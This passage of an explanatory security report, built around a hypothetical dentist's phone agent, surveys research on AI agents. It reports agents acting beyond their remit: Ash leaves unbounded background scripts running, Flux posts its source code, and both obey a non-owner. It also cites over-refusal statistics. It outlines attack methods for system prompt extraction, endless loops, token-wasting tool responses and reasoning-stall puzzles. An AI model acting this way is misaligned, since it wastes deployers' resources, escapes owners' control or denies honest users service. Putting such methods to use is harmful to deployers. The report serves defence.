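4. The first model uses that description to write a better query. Text recovered from one section helps it ask about the next.
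5. A third component tracks how many new words each round adds. It ends the search when the additions dry up, and forces a change of direction when a pattern of steady guidance and large additions suggests that the target is making things up.

The researchers judge the extracted text in three ways. Fidelity is how closely the text resembles the original. Functionality is how closely a system running on the extracted text behaves like the original system. Adversarial utility is how much having the extracted text raises the success rate of another attack.

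The fidelity of an extracted prompt is hard to measure. Li and colleagues describe a prompt that tells an agent to read a user's calendar and summarise coming events. A version telling the agent to refuse to do these things scored 84 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, while a faithful summary in a different format scored 27. The researchers therefore also compare the meaning of whole texts and count how many of the original's important terms appear in the extracted version.

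Against the chatbot, ExtraHerO's texts averaged 75 out of 100 for similarity of meaning, and the best older attack averaged 63. ExtraHerO recovered 31 per cent of the important terms, compared with 20 per cent for the best older attack. Results varied widely between prompts. In one of its best cases, against a warehouse stock-control assistant, ExtraHerO recovered the assistant's three functions and its rule for reordering when fewer than ten units remained. It also invented duties, such as checking suppliers' reliability and complying with regulations, but still scored 100 per cent for important terms because that measure doesn't penalise additions.

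The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which the researchers chose because it follows complicated instructions reliably. GPT-4o is now an older model, so the scores are weak evidence about current chatbots.

Li and colleagues also tested six agents that operate phones, websites or computers by looking at the screen. They put the attacker's queries on a web page as visible text, and the agents typed their answers. Most older attacks recovered none of the important terms. ExtraHerO recovered between 4 and 77 per cent. The lowest figure was for an agent whose prompt contained very long descriptions of its tools, which seem to offer some protection.

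Hiding part of the output can also fail if the agent can write text somewhere else. Praetorian's *Exploiting LLM Write Primitives* describes an application whose developers restricted the chat to fixed templates, but the model could still copy its hidden instructions into form fields. The dentist could have the same problem if the agent added notes to an appointment and the booking system sent them to the caller in a confirmation.

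*From Recon to Full System Prompt Exfiltration*, Akdag's poster at DEF CON 34, suggests that attackers don't always need an elaborate method. It reports an authorised attack on a company's deployed customer-service chatbot. Using only a browser, and without logging in, an attacker could obtain the complete system prompt, descriptions of the internal tools and details of the bot's infrastructure. The attack had five stages, each of which exploited a separate design flaw. The poster's abstract names neither the company nor the flaws, so it can't be used to judge how common they are. But if the attack needed all five flaws, fixing any one of them might have stopped it, which supports the view that failures like this come from the way a particular product was built.

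### Telling the agent to keep quiet

The easiest defence is to tell the agent not to disclose its prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested two versions of this instruction on four models. One was a single sentence asking the model not to share its configuration. The other, about 2,500 characters long, listed the types of attack that JustAsk uses and explained how to respond to them. The figures below measure the similarity between the extracted text and the true prompt.

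| Model | No instruction | Single sentence | List of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The single sentence reduced average similarity by 6.0 per cent, and the list of attacks by 18.4 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5, the score was slightly higher with the single sentence, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

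These reductions probably understate the protection, because a response can resemble the prompt without leaking any of it. Zheng and colleagues built the test prompts from material JustAsk had extracted earlier, and much of it was generic, such as instructions to be helpful, be honest and refuse to assist with illegal activity. A model that disclosed nothing but described how a well-behaved assistant acts would still score well above zero, so a similarity of 0.587 doesn't mean that 59 per cent of the prompt leaked. In tests by Li and colleagues, which used a different similarity measure, several attacks on screen-operating agents scored between 50 and 70 out of 100 without recovering any important terms.

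Li and colleagues also found that an instruction against disclosure protected the details of a prompt much better than its gist. When GPT-4o was told to ignore requests for its configuration, ExtraHerO's score for overall meaning fell from 81 to 73, while its recovery of important terms fell from 50 to 15 per cent. None of the attacks in that test had been designed to get round a defence, so a determined attacker might do better.

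Zheng and colleagues first planned to hide passwords and access keys in the test prompts and see whether JustAsk could obtain them, but dropped the idea because such secrets proved impractical to extract and seldom appear in real prompts. For a deployer who has to keep one sensitive figure in the prompt, the risk may therefore be lower than the similarity scores suggest. Putting a password there would still be reckless, since a single successful extraction would expose it.

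The longer instruction may also make the model refuse ordinary requests. It lists translation requests, format requests, claims of urgency and flattery as warning signs. A patient in pain who asks in Spanish for a list of prices could match three of these without wanting anything improper. Zheng and colleagues measured how much the attacks recovered, but not how often the defended models refused such requests. They call the 18.4 per cent reduction the practical upper limit for instructions of this kind, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one such instruction.

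Another type of defence tries to avoid giving the model readable instructions. ProxyPrompt, for example, replaces the prompt with numbers that produce much the same behaviour but conceal the wording. Finding those numbers requires access to the model's internals, so a dental practice that rents a model couldn't do it without the provider's help. A caller could still learn the discount rule by asking for a discount, even with the wording hidden.

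### Whether leaks matter

People who study extraction often treat the prompt as valuable property. Li and colleagues call it critical intellectual property and argue that an attacker can copy a service at almost no cost. This is plausible for a product that is little more than a clever prompt, but their results suggest that the wording may matter less than prompt owners think. The prompts ExtraHerO extracted were clearly closer to the originals than those from older attacks, but systems running on them behaved only 2.3 per cent more like the original chatbots, possibly because the underlying model, which a competitor can also rent, already provides much of the behaviour.

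A leaked prompt can also help an attacker plan what to try next. Zheng and colleagues call extraction the reconnaissance stage of a larger attack. If an attacker learns that an agent will discuss an otherwise forbidden subject in an educational context, he can claim an educational purpose. Akamai, which sells security products for AI applications, similarly argues that knowing an application's hidden context lets attackers tailor their injections to it, which can get round the model's built-in protections.

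Li and colleagues tried to measure this advantage with a harmless follow-up attack that tried to make the chatbot print a particular sentence. It succeeded 13 per cent of the time without an extracted prompt and 77 per cent of the time with ExtraHerO's text. However, the two versions of the attack were also worded differently. The version without an extracted prompt told the model to ignore its instructions, while the other asked it to print the sentence to confirm that it had received the text below. The milder wording could account for much of the increase, since the same attack succeeded 41 per cent of the time with text from an older method that had recovered almost none of the important terms. ExtraHerO's lead over the next-best method was only six percentage points. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much an accurately extracted prompt helps an attacker.

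OWASP tells deployers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. On this view, a harmful leak exposes an earlier mistake, such as putting a database password in the prompt or letting the model decide who counts as an administrator. Rewriting the prompt to resist extraction would not correct either mistake.

The organisation's 2026 list replaces "system prompt leakage" with the broader "hidden context exposure", which also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policies and anything else the model reads but the user doesn't see. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the new entry treats exposure as an amplifier of other attacks and grades its severity from informational to critical. This partly accepts the concern that leaked context can give attackers a map of the system, because a tool description can be useful to them even if it contains no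 password. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* gives the example of a support bot whose prompt includes the code for premium customers. Someone who extracts the code might pose as a premium customer. The remedy is still to check the customer's status outside the model.

xAI publishes Grok's prompts, and OpenAI keeps the base instructions for its Codex programming agent in a public code repository, from which Willison has quoted them. These examples show that a company can run a widely used agent without relying on its instructions staying secret. They don't prove that disclosure is harmless, since a company can choose which prompts to publish.

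Secrecy can also inconvenience honest users. In his post on GPT-5, Willison asked OpenAI to document the hidden message because he wanted to know everything the model was reading. Without that documentation, a developer whose application produces oddly formatted answers may spend a long time looking for a fault in their own prompt.

For the dentist, a leak would matter more for some lines of the prompt than for others. The opening hours and price list are public anyway. Revealing the ban on discussing one patient with another does no harm, provided that something else protects the records. The description of the look-up tool is more sensitive, because a caller could learn from it that a name and date of birth are enough to find a patient. The practice should fix this by asking for better proof of identity rather than relying on secrecy, since anyone who has booked an appointment already knows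 what the agent asks for.

The discount is the only item in the prompt whose value depends on secrecy. Even if the practice moved the discount rule into the booking program, much as Popoca Moran and colleagues did with their highest freight rate, patients could still discover it by comparing bills.

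## Why agents loop, and whether the fault lies in the model or the program

When the dentist's caller got the agent to ask for the same confirmation eleven more times, the two were in a loop, each answering the other. Two AI agents can do the same with no human on the line. An agent can also loop on its own, either because the model writes a reply that doesn't end or because the surrounding program keeps running the model and its tools without getting back to the caller. These loops have different causes, so a limit that stops one may not stop another.

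### Replies that don't end

A language model generates one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including a stop token that marks the end of the reply. The program keeps running the model until it produces the stop token or the reply reaches a maximum length. If the chance of stopping were the same at every step, the average reply length without that maximum would be one divided by that chance. Lowering the chance from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20,000 would therefore raise the average from 200 tokens to 20,000. In real models the chance varies from step to step, but an attacker who can lower it at every step will still get a longer reply.

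Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, did this with an automated search. It looks for a text that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

Σᵢ P(stop | first *i* tokens) + λ · *L*

The sum includes the stop token's probability at every position because the attacker can't know in advance where the model would have stopped. *L* measures how badly the model predicts the whole text, and λ sets the weight of *L*. *L* matters because the search works on the prompt and the reply together, but the attacker can send only the prompt. The model has to produce the reply itself, so the reply must be something it would plausibly write.

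The search also requires knowing how a small change to the prompt would affect the result, but tokens are discrete and can't be changed gradually. Dong and colleagues therefore let each position hold a weighted blend of all possible tokens, adjusted the weights gradually, and chose actual tokens at the end.

The study tested 13 open models. On the six not trained as assistants, the prompts produced text about 90 per cent or more of the maximum length, compared with 0 to 40 per cent for ordinary requests. But the search for these prompts mainly relies on full access to the model's weights, which a caller doesn't have. It also produces strings that nobody could read out over the phone.

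*Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about speech. Earlier attacks used misspellings and meaningless characters, which are hard to get through a speech recogniser. The obvious spoken alternative is to tell the system to keep repeating "Hello". Gao and colleagues tried 125 plain-language requests on seven models, asking for repetition, counting, recursive patterns, long articles or long programs, with requested lengths from 1,000 to 16,000. The models either refused or stopped early, and the average reply was under 2,000 tokens.

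Gao and colleagues attribute this ceiling to training, arguing that a model seldom writes more than the longest answers in the examples that taught it to act as an assistant. To test this, they further trained GPT-4o on ten examples, one of which was an extremely long repetition. When they asked the altered model to repeat something, it continued to its cap of 16,384 tokens, while a copy trained on ten ordinary examples averaged 489. The altered model still answered ordinary questions just as well, and the training cost less than a dollar.

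A caller can't retrain the dentist's model, so this kind of poisoning is a risk only if somebody else has tampered with the model. If the explanation for the ceiling is right, the ceiling should rise as providers train their models on longer answers, and the 2024 figure is probably already too low. Even 2,000 tokens would take around ten minutes to speak. A cap on the length of each reply prevents such long answers whatever the model does, and a dentist's agent rarely needs to say more than a few sentences at once. A model can also keep reasoning without speaking, which the caller would experience as a stall.

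### Tool calls that repeat

A cap on each reply doesn't limit how many replies the program requests. In the 2023 post *LLM Apps*, the security blogger wunderwuzzi23 used an instruction in retrieved text to make ChatGPT call a tool repeatedly. ChatGPT seemed to stop after ten calls in one turn, and the user could also end the reply with a button. The user paid a flat subscription, so OpenAI bore the cost of the calls. The blogger warned that an unattended service processing untrusted data might be less well protected.

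*Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a user could deliberately cause such loops. The researchers added a command to an ordinary request, telling the agent to keep repeating its previous actions. They ran 144 test cases in a simulator, where a second language model stood in for the tools, and also built two working agents, one for email and one for spreadsheets. The figures below are the percentages of tasks the agents failed to complete.

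| Agent | No attack | Loop command from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 15.3 | 59.4 |
| Simulated, GPT-4 | 9.1 | 32.1 |
| Simulated, Claude 2 | 10.5 | 88.1 |
| Email agent | 0 | 90 |
| Spreadsheet agent | 0 | 85 |

Claude 2 was more reliable than GPT-3.5-Turbo without an attack but much less reliable under one, so a model's normal reliability was a poor guide to its resistance to attack. All three models are now very old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

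The failure rate was 20 per cent when the command arrived in an email that the agent read, and zero when it was in a spreadsheet. But when an attacker used the spreadsheet agent to pass its results to the email agent, the email agent failed in 80 per cent of cases, so an agent that is hard to disrupt can still disrupt another.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues also showed the agents made-up examples in which an agent kept responding with confusion and asking for confirmation. This attack was closer to the dentist's caller, but it had no effect on either working agent. The caller has an advantage over made-up examples because his answers really are unclear, and a careful receptionist would ask again.

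Filters are unlikely to catch these requests, because asking an agent to do something again is not harmful in itself. When the researchers asked the model whether loop commands broke its policies, it flagged none of them. When they asked about malfunctions in general, it flagged 20 per cent of the complete requests. By contrast, it flagged all the requests to steal data.

The loops in *Breaking Agents* ended when the agent reached its maximum number of passes, with the user's task still unfinished.

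Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, found a way to waste far more while the agent still completed its task. Their attacker controls a tool instead of the conversation. In the dentist's case, the attacker might have broken into the calendar supplier's server. The altered tool requires the agent to write out a long list at each of several numbered stages. It responds with progress notices, or asks for a correction if the agent shortens the list, and returns the real result only after the last stage.

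In tests on six models, the attack made outputs far longer. On one set of tasks, Mistral Large normally wrote 87 tokens per query but wrote 57,255 under the attack, 658 times as many. On another set, Llama 3.3 wrote almost 82,000 tokens per query. It followed the scheme and still completed the task 96 per cent of the time, compared with a normal completion rate of 98 per cent. The attack also roughly halved the speed of ordinary work running on the same hardware.

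Zhou and colleagues capped each reply at 16,384 tokens, but the agent could write one long reply after another. If a program allows *n* replies of up to *M* tokens each, the attacker can use up to *nM* tokens. Limits on total tokens or tool calls contained the cost but did not reliably stop the attack, which in most models used as much of the allowance as it could. Monitors for suspicious or unsafe behaviour flagged the attack less than 3 per cent of the time.

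The tests ran in a simulator on simple tasks that needed only one tool, so the amounts could differ in a real product. It is also hard to blame the model alone for following directions from a tool that its deployer installed.

### Where the limit has to go

Most frameworks for building agents let developers limit the number of passes. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched for projects where no effective limit applied. Their program, IAL-Scan, reads an agent's source code without running it and looks for what they call infinite agentic loops. It works in three steps:

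1. It traces the routes by which the result of one step can cause the program to repeat that step. Some of these routes are hidden inside the framework and don't look like loops in the developer's own code.
2. It keeps the routes that include something costly, such as a model call, or something that grows, such as the message history.
3. It checks whether a limit covers the whole route, and reports the routes without one.

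IAL-Scan examined 6,549 open-source agent projects and reported 74 possible failures. The researchers reviewed them by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. Unlimited retries accounted for 17 of the failures, repeated tool calls for 16, and conversations between agents for 14.

Fewer than 1 per cent of the projects had a confirmed failure. That is a minimum, because the researchers later found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed, and they had excluded agents that make no progress in ways that can't be seen in the code. But they confirmed the 68 failures by reading code, so these are loops that could run without limit, and some may never do so in practice.

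One of the failures was in a template that Nvidia publishes for building virtual assistants. If the model returned an empty answer, the program added a message prompting it for a proper one and tried again, with no limit on retries. Each retry also made the context longer. In another project, the program kept prompting the model for a plan until it returned one that the program could parse and accept.

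Both loops would have ended if the model had given a good answer. Hou and colleagues don't count this exit condition as a limit, because the model might never meet it. In 26 of the 68 failures, whether the loop ended depended on the model in this way.

A limit also has to count every pass through the loop. Suppose the dentist's supplier allows ten passes per run, then adds a checker that starts a new run and resets the count whenever a booking looks incomplete. A caller who keeps giving an impossible date of birth could trigger restart after restart without any run exceeding ten passes. Hou and colleagues warn of the same problem when an inner agent is capped but an outer evaluator can keep sending the work back. The supplier also needs to limit restarts, or set one total for the whole call.

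Limits on loops can be hard to find. IAL-Scan's six false alarms were all real loops with a working limit that it did not detect, such as a default setting in the framework or a counter elsewhere in the code. A developer reading the same code could also miss a limit, or assume there is one when there isn't.

All 68 failures lacked a strong limit, which seems to place the fault in the program, but that is partly because Hou and colleagues were looking for missing limits. A scan of source code also can't show whether a better model would have stopped sooner.

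### Agents that keep each other talking

Two language models can keep talking for as long as their programs let them, whereas a human caller eventually gets tired or has to leave. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) ran 50 conversations between two small models, each 25 turns long and with a different opening sentence. In 35 of them, the models fell into repeating the same or similar text. One conversation that began with train stations at night turned into a list of local shops and services that the speaker liked to visit.

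Neither model had been trained as an assistant or given any instructions. Each received only the other's latest output, which was at most 50 tokens. A model that receives only a repetitive fragment has little else to continue. The result is evidence that models without assistant training tend to loop, but a deployed agent also has a task and a record of the conversation.

Shapira and colleagues tested agents that had both, as well as tools and persistent memory. The idea came from a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. It turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then made four attempts to cause a real loop:

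1. A researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, waited about three minutes and stopped.
2. The researcher asked Ash to record the time of each check in the same file that it was checking, so that every check would cause another change. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.
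3. The researcher asked Ash to compare notes with another agent, Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code publicly to compare the two. After about six minutes it resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.
4. The researcher told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. This conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

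The only lasting conversation was therefore the one in which a researcher had told both agents to keep replying. Their mistake was to accept this instruction from someone who wasn't their owner. The instruction didn't say when to stop, and neither agent asked.

The nine-day exchange used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost 30 cents at a hypothetical price of $5 per million, or more if that count leaves out text the agents process again before each reply. In the attack by Zhou and colleagues, Llama 3.3 generated more than 60,000 tokens for a single query. How long a loop lasts is therefore a poor guide to its cost. A deployer who watches only for sudden spending could miss a slow loop for weeks, while monitoring only for long conversations could miss an expensive query that ends in minutes.

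During the exchange, the two agents also designed a procedure for coordinating their work, and Flux created a scheduled task to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. A filter for repeated messages might not have caught this conversation, because the messages kept changing.

On the structural view, agents loop because the model doesn't recognise that it is getting nowhere. Ash's behaviour only partly fits this. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten monitored files instead of one, Ash said this would waste resources and that the processes would be hard to stop later. It then offered to build a larger version and left the existing scripts running. Ash also diagnosed Flux's confusion correctly and did nothing about it. In both cases the agent could describe the problem when it came up in conversation, but didn't act on it.

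### What remains after the conversation

Ash's scripts kept running after the conversation that created them had ended, so a limit on conversation length would not have stopped them. Stored data can cause a similar problem. Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference in 2026, classify an agent's resources by when the program releases them:

- If the program frees memory after each exchange, an attacker has to exhaust it with a single request, for example by having the agent load a huge file many times.
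- If the program keeps data until the session ends, the attacker can build it up over many exchanges.
- If the program never deletes the data, the attacker can build it up over any number of sessions.

The researchers built a testing tool, AgentDoS, that locates code where an agent stores data. A language model then writes ordinary-sounding requests that should reach that code, and revises them based on how much memory or disk space they use. AgentDoS found 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 widely used open-source agents. Fifteen of the vulnerabilities now have CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known security flaws.

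In the paper's main example, an agent could download files for tasks such as reviewing scientific literature. The developers had limited each session to about ten exchanges and each download to 30 seconds, or roughly 300 megabytes. But the program never deleted the files, and anyone could open a new session. About 34 such downloads would fill a 10-gigabyte disk, the default size in the tests. Both limits worked, but neither capped the total data stored.

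A better model would not have helped much, because each new session looks like a first request for a file and the model has no record of earlier sessions. The developers could set a stricter limit on downloads, but Luo and colleagues point out that this might prevent the agent from collecting all the papers an honest user needs.

Shapira and colleagues used email to exhaust storage. A researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her, and each created a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent about ten emails with attachments of around 10 megabytes, until the agents' owner, whom they hadn't warned, confirmed that the email server was no longer available.

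Attachments of that size could fill a small mailbox whether or not an AI agent was reading it. The agents kept the memory file, which doesn't seem to have caused the failure, and gave no warning as the storage filled up. The case is better evidence that the server needed a larger quota and an alarm than that language models are prone to loops.

### What a long conversation costs

The dentist's caller doesn't need a tool server or a ten-megabyte attachment to run up a bill, because he can simply keep talking. Suppose that the context starts at *c* tokens and each turn adds *k*. The model reads *c* tokens before its first reply, *c* + *k* before its second, *c* + 2*k* before its third, and so on. Over *N* turns it reads this many tokens:

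*Nc* + *kN*(*N* − 1)/2

With a starting context of 2,000 tokens, 200 new tokens per turn and 100 turns, the first term is 200,000 and the second is 990,000. The total is 1,190,000 tokens, although the conversation contains only about 20,000. If the caller continues to 200 turns, the total rises to 4,380,000, or 3.7 times as much.

At a hypothetical price of $2 per million input tokens, input costs $2.38 for the 100-turn call and $8.76 for the 200-turn call. Output tokens, speech recognition, speech synthesis and the phone line cost extra.

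Caching can reduce this cost. After processing a piece of text, a provider can store some of that work for a short time and charge less if the next request begins with the same text. Suppose cached text costs a tenth of the normal price and the cache works perfectly. Over 100 turns, the model reads 21,800 tokens for the first time at full price and rereads the other 1,168,200 at the lower price. The bill falls from $2.38 to about 28 cents. It still grows almost with the square of the number of turns, because the model rereads just as much text as before. Doubling the call to 200 turns would raise the bill to about 95 cents, or 3.4 times as much.

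Caches don't always work this well. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, September 2026), a paper on denial of wallet, reports cache-hit shares of about 14 to 43 per cent in one set of tests on a Mistral model. Even at 43 per cent, the dentist's 100-turn call would still cost about $1.47.

The attack assumes that the attacker has broken into a service that the agent already uses as a tool. The service returns plausible results with extra text and an invitation to call it again. The program adds each result to the context, so the deployer pays for the extra text at every later model call. In a small test with GPT-5.5, 400 tokens of padding in the first result added just over 400 tokens to each of the next three calls. When every result contained padding, the additions were 404, 812 and 1,214 tokens, growing steadily as the formula assumes.

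Zhang, Xia and colleagues then measured larger attacks in 243 sessions across six families of models. In the most extreme session, the model processed 14,293 times as much text as its first call contained. The most expensive attack for which they had prices cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive ordinary session. The multiple makes the attacks sound much more expensive than they were because it also depends on how short the first call was. An attacker would need many such sessions to do serious damage to a business, but some deployers run thousands of sessions a day.

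The ordinary sessions used a different task, so the comparison with 2.5 cents is only approximate. Over the same four turns, the simplest attack cost 25 to 31 per cent more than an ordinary session. A version that started with small results and enlarged them later had almost no effect on cost with one provider and lowered it with the other. The large bills in the main experiment therefore seem to have depended heavily on how long the attack kept the session going.

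A deployer could shorten the context by deleting old tool results, but the agent may need them. The researchers tested this with two providers on 12 tasks that required information from earlier steps. When the program deleted old results, the agents completed two tasks with each provider. When it replaced them with short summaries of the facts, they completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. In a separate set of tasks, keeping the full results cost 21 to 36 per cent more than deleting or summarising them. Deletion could also cause a loop on a phone line, since an agent that no longer has the caller's name has to ask for it again.

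The researchers reported the problem to several companies and open-source projects. One was the Python toolkit for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools. Its maintainers closed the report, saying that the application running the agent decides which results go back into the model's context. Zhang, Xia and colleagues also place the control in the application, because it is the only part of the system that has both the task and the budget and also decides whether to make another call.

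### Which loops a turn limit stops

Developers use "turn" to mean either one pass through the model or one exchange with the caller. In the table, we assume that the dentist's supplier has limited the number of both.

| Loop | Effect of a turn limit | What else the supplier needs |
|---|---|---|
| A single reply that doesn't end | None, because the whole reply is one turn | A cap on reply length |
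| Repeated model and tool calls | Stops the loop if the count includes every restart | A way to finish or hand over the task |
| A tool that demands long, repeated calls | Shortens the loop, but the tool can use up the allowance | A limit on total tokens or spending |
| A caller who keeps the agent answering | Ends the call, but he can ring again | A limit across calls |
| Two agents answering each other | Stops the conversation if neither can start a new one | An end date for scheduled tasks |
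| Background scripts and stored files | None, because they outlast the conversation | Time limits on scripts and a storage quota |

If a loop never ends, the program is at fault, because ordinary code can count passes and stop the loop. The model has more influence on whether a loop starts and whether the agent does anything useful before reaching the limit. In *Breaking Agents*, the limits stopped the loops, but the tasks still failed. A better model might have ignored the command to repeat itself, as GPT-4 did more often than GPT-3.5-Turbo. Ash stopped on its own when the researcher gave it a task with a clear end.

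A low limit would catch more loops, but it would also interrupt more legitimate work. In tests by Zhang, Xia and colleagues, a fixed cap on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks at the sixth turn, because they needed eight to twelve steps. Booking a dental appointment takes fewer tool calls than those tasks, so the practice could set a fairly low cap on passes. It can't limit exchanges as tightly, because a patient who is hard of hearing may need almost everything repeated. The caller with no toothache can stay just under a limit set for that patient, then hang up and call again.

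## How a conversation can stall an agent

An agent can stop being useful without breaking any rule. Developers want a model to think hard about difficult questions, a guardrail to block dangerous messages, and a receptionist agent to be patient with confused callers. Any of these behaviors can stall the agent if it goes too far.

### Endless reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The deployer usually pays for this text, but the caller never hears it. If a model generates 100 tokens a second, 17,000 tokens of reasoning mean almost three minutes of silence. Callers in the tests by Popoca Moran and colleagues typically waited two to three seconds.

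Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, searched for short inputs that make a model keep generating. Their attacker can send text to a commercial service and measure the length of the reply, but can't see the model's weights or its token probabilities. He pays for each query and can send only about ten a minute. The search works as follows:

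1. It picks a batch of candidates, each a list of 20 numbers.
2. A fixed random matrix expands each list into 20 embeddings, the much longer lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model.
3. It replaces each embedding with the nearest real token from an open model's vocabulary, which produces a text of 20 tokens.
4. It sends each text to the target and records the length of the reply.
5. It draws the next batch from around the candidates with the longest replies, and repeats.

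The matrix makes the search practical because the search only has to adjust 20 numbers. With a model that uses 4,096 numbers per token, searching the embeddings directly would mean adjusting about 82,000.

The researchers attacked eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and counted a reply of 4,096 tokens as a success. A search of 10,000 tokens was enough for four of the models, while the others needed up to 100,000. The paper gives prices for some of the searches, ranging from 2 to 44 cents. One target, Llama 3.2, has no separate reasoning stage, so the "infinite thinking" in the paper's subtitle also covers answers that are just very long.

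The paper's most alarming figures are a hundredfold increase in waiting time and a fall in throughput to 1 per cent of normal. Both come from servers the researchers ran themselves to avoid disrupting commercial services. One server had four consumer graphics cards and slowed down even when the researchers capped replies at 256 tokens. Ten such replies a minute come to at most 43 tokens a second, so a modest number of ordinary customers could have overloaded that server too. The figures are a warning to businesses that run a model on small machines, but they are weak evidence that one caller could slow down a large provider.

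A detector for repeated phrases gave little protection, because the replies repeated ideas more than exact words. Scheduling worked better. The server gave each request 1,024 tokens of processing and then sent it to the back of the queue, which stopped a single attacker from monopolising the machine. This scheduling also delayed legitimate requests for long answers, and several attackers together could still fill the queue. Li and colleagues write in their conference slides that "no easy fix is available yet".

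Readable puzzles can also make a model reason for a long time. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted puzzles in material that a model retrieved to answer someone else's question, along with a reason to solve the puzzle first. Three models used an average of about 21,000 reasoning tokens on Sudoku, compared with about 8,900 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which people find harder. The researchers suspect that a puzzle with many small, checkable steps gives a model more chances to find a mistake and go back.

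On one set of easy questions, a planted puzzle increased the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 from about 160 tokens to 7,440, or 46 times as much, and o1 still answered every question correctly. The multiple is large mainly because the questions needed little reasoning to begin with. The attack added about 6,400 to 7,300 tokens on each of the five sets of questions.

Kumar and colleagues argue that newer models are more vulnerable. On one set of questions, reasoning under attack rose from 2,180 tokens with OpenAI's o3-mini to 3,610 with GPT-5, and from 1,710 with Claude 3.7 to about 3,900 with Claude Fable 5. But on the easy set it fell from 4,900 with o3-mini to 2,940 with GPT-5, so the trend may depend on the task.

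*ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that a user could type himself. The researchers trained a language model to write short logic puzzles and rewarded it for puzzles that a small predictor estimated would draw long replies. The predictor based its estimates on an open model's internal activity as that model read each puzzle. Measuring real replies would have slowed training more and more as the replies got longer. Puzzles averaging 60 tokens drew an average of 17,096 tokens across ten models, compared with 1,158 for simple factual questions. The average was 19,015 for Claude 4.5, 9,746 for GPT-5 and 20,930 for Gemini 3.

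An attacker can get much of this effect without training anything. Responses to problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, averaged 11,926 tokens, about 70 per cent of the average for the puzzles. The difference was much larger for GPT-5, which used only 2,222 tokens on the contest problems.

Honest customers may sometimes stall an agent too. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites a finding that when a question lacks a necessary fact, reasoning models tend to repeat the same reasoning instead of declining to answer. For example, a patient might ask what she'll owe after insurance without naming the insurer or the treatment.

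| Input | Could a user type it? | Could a caller say it? |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkTrap's machine-made strings | Yes, by pasting them into a chat | Very unlikely, because they aren't ordinary language |
| OverThink's puzzles | Yes, but the tests planted them in retrieved material | Parts of them, though long calculations are awkward to dictate |
| ReasoningBomb's puzzles | Yes | Yes, since they are only a few sentences long |
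| Contest mathematics | Yes | Yes, if the problem needs no diagram |
| A question with a missing fact | Yes | Yes, without meaning any harm |

Filters have trouble detecting readable puzzles. Two input checks and an output monitor together flagged only 1.6 per cent of ReasoningBomb's attacks on one model. The dentist's agent can use an easier test, which is whether a request is relevant to its job, because patients don't need a logic puzzle solved to book an appointment.

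A cap on reasoning also helps. Liu and colleagues simulated a server on which one request in ten was an attack. The attacks took up 64 per cent of the computing time when replies could run to 32,000 tokens, and 27 per cent when the limit was 4,000. They consider the lower limit impractical for services that solve hard problems. A dental practice could set an even lower limit if the agent, on reaching it, tells the caller it can't answer instead of staying silent.

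### Needless refusal

A guardrail stalls an agent when it blocks a harmless message. Dental patients mention drugs, needles and blood, and say that a tooth is "killing" them, so a guardrail that reacts to individual words could raise many false alarms.

*PGuard* (2026) presents a family of guardrails that blocked an average of 3.7 to 5.1 per cent of harmless text queries in tests on real-world traffic. The chance that a guardrail wrongly blocks a caller grows with each message. If every message carried the same independent risk, guardrails with these rates would block roughly 30 to 40 per cent of honest callers at least once in ten messages.

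False alarms probably cluster, so that most callers have no trouble while a few have nearly every sentence blocked. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined requests from people defending computer networks in an authorised competition. Models refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of equivalent requests without them. The false alarm rate also depends on the guardrail. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), one guardrail's rate rose from 1.8 to 10.6 per cent as the number of suspicious words in a harmless prompt went from one to three, while two others gave no false alarms.

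Telling a model to be more careful can leave more harmless prompts unanswered than adding a separate guard model does. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a model without safeguards refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. With a guard model, 26 went unanswered, and with an added prompt that primed the model to refuse, 39 did.

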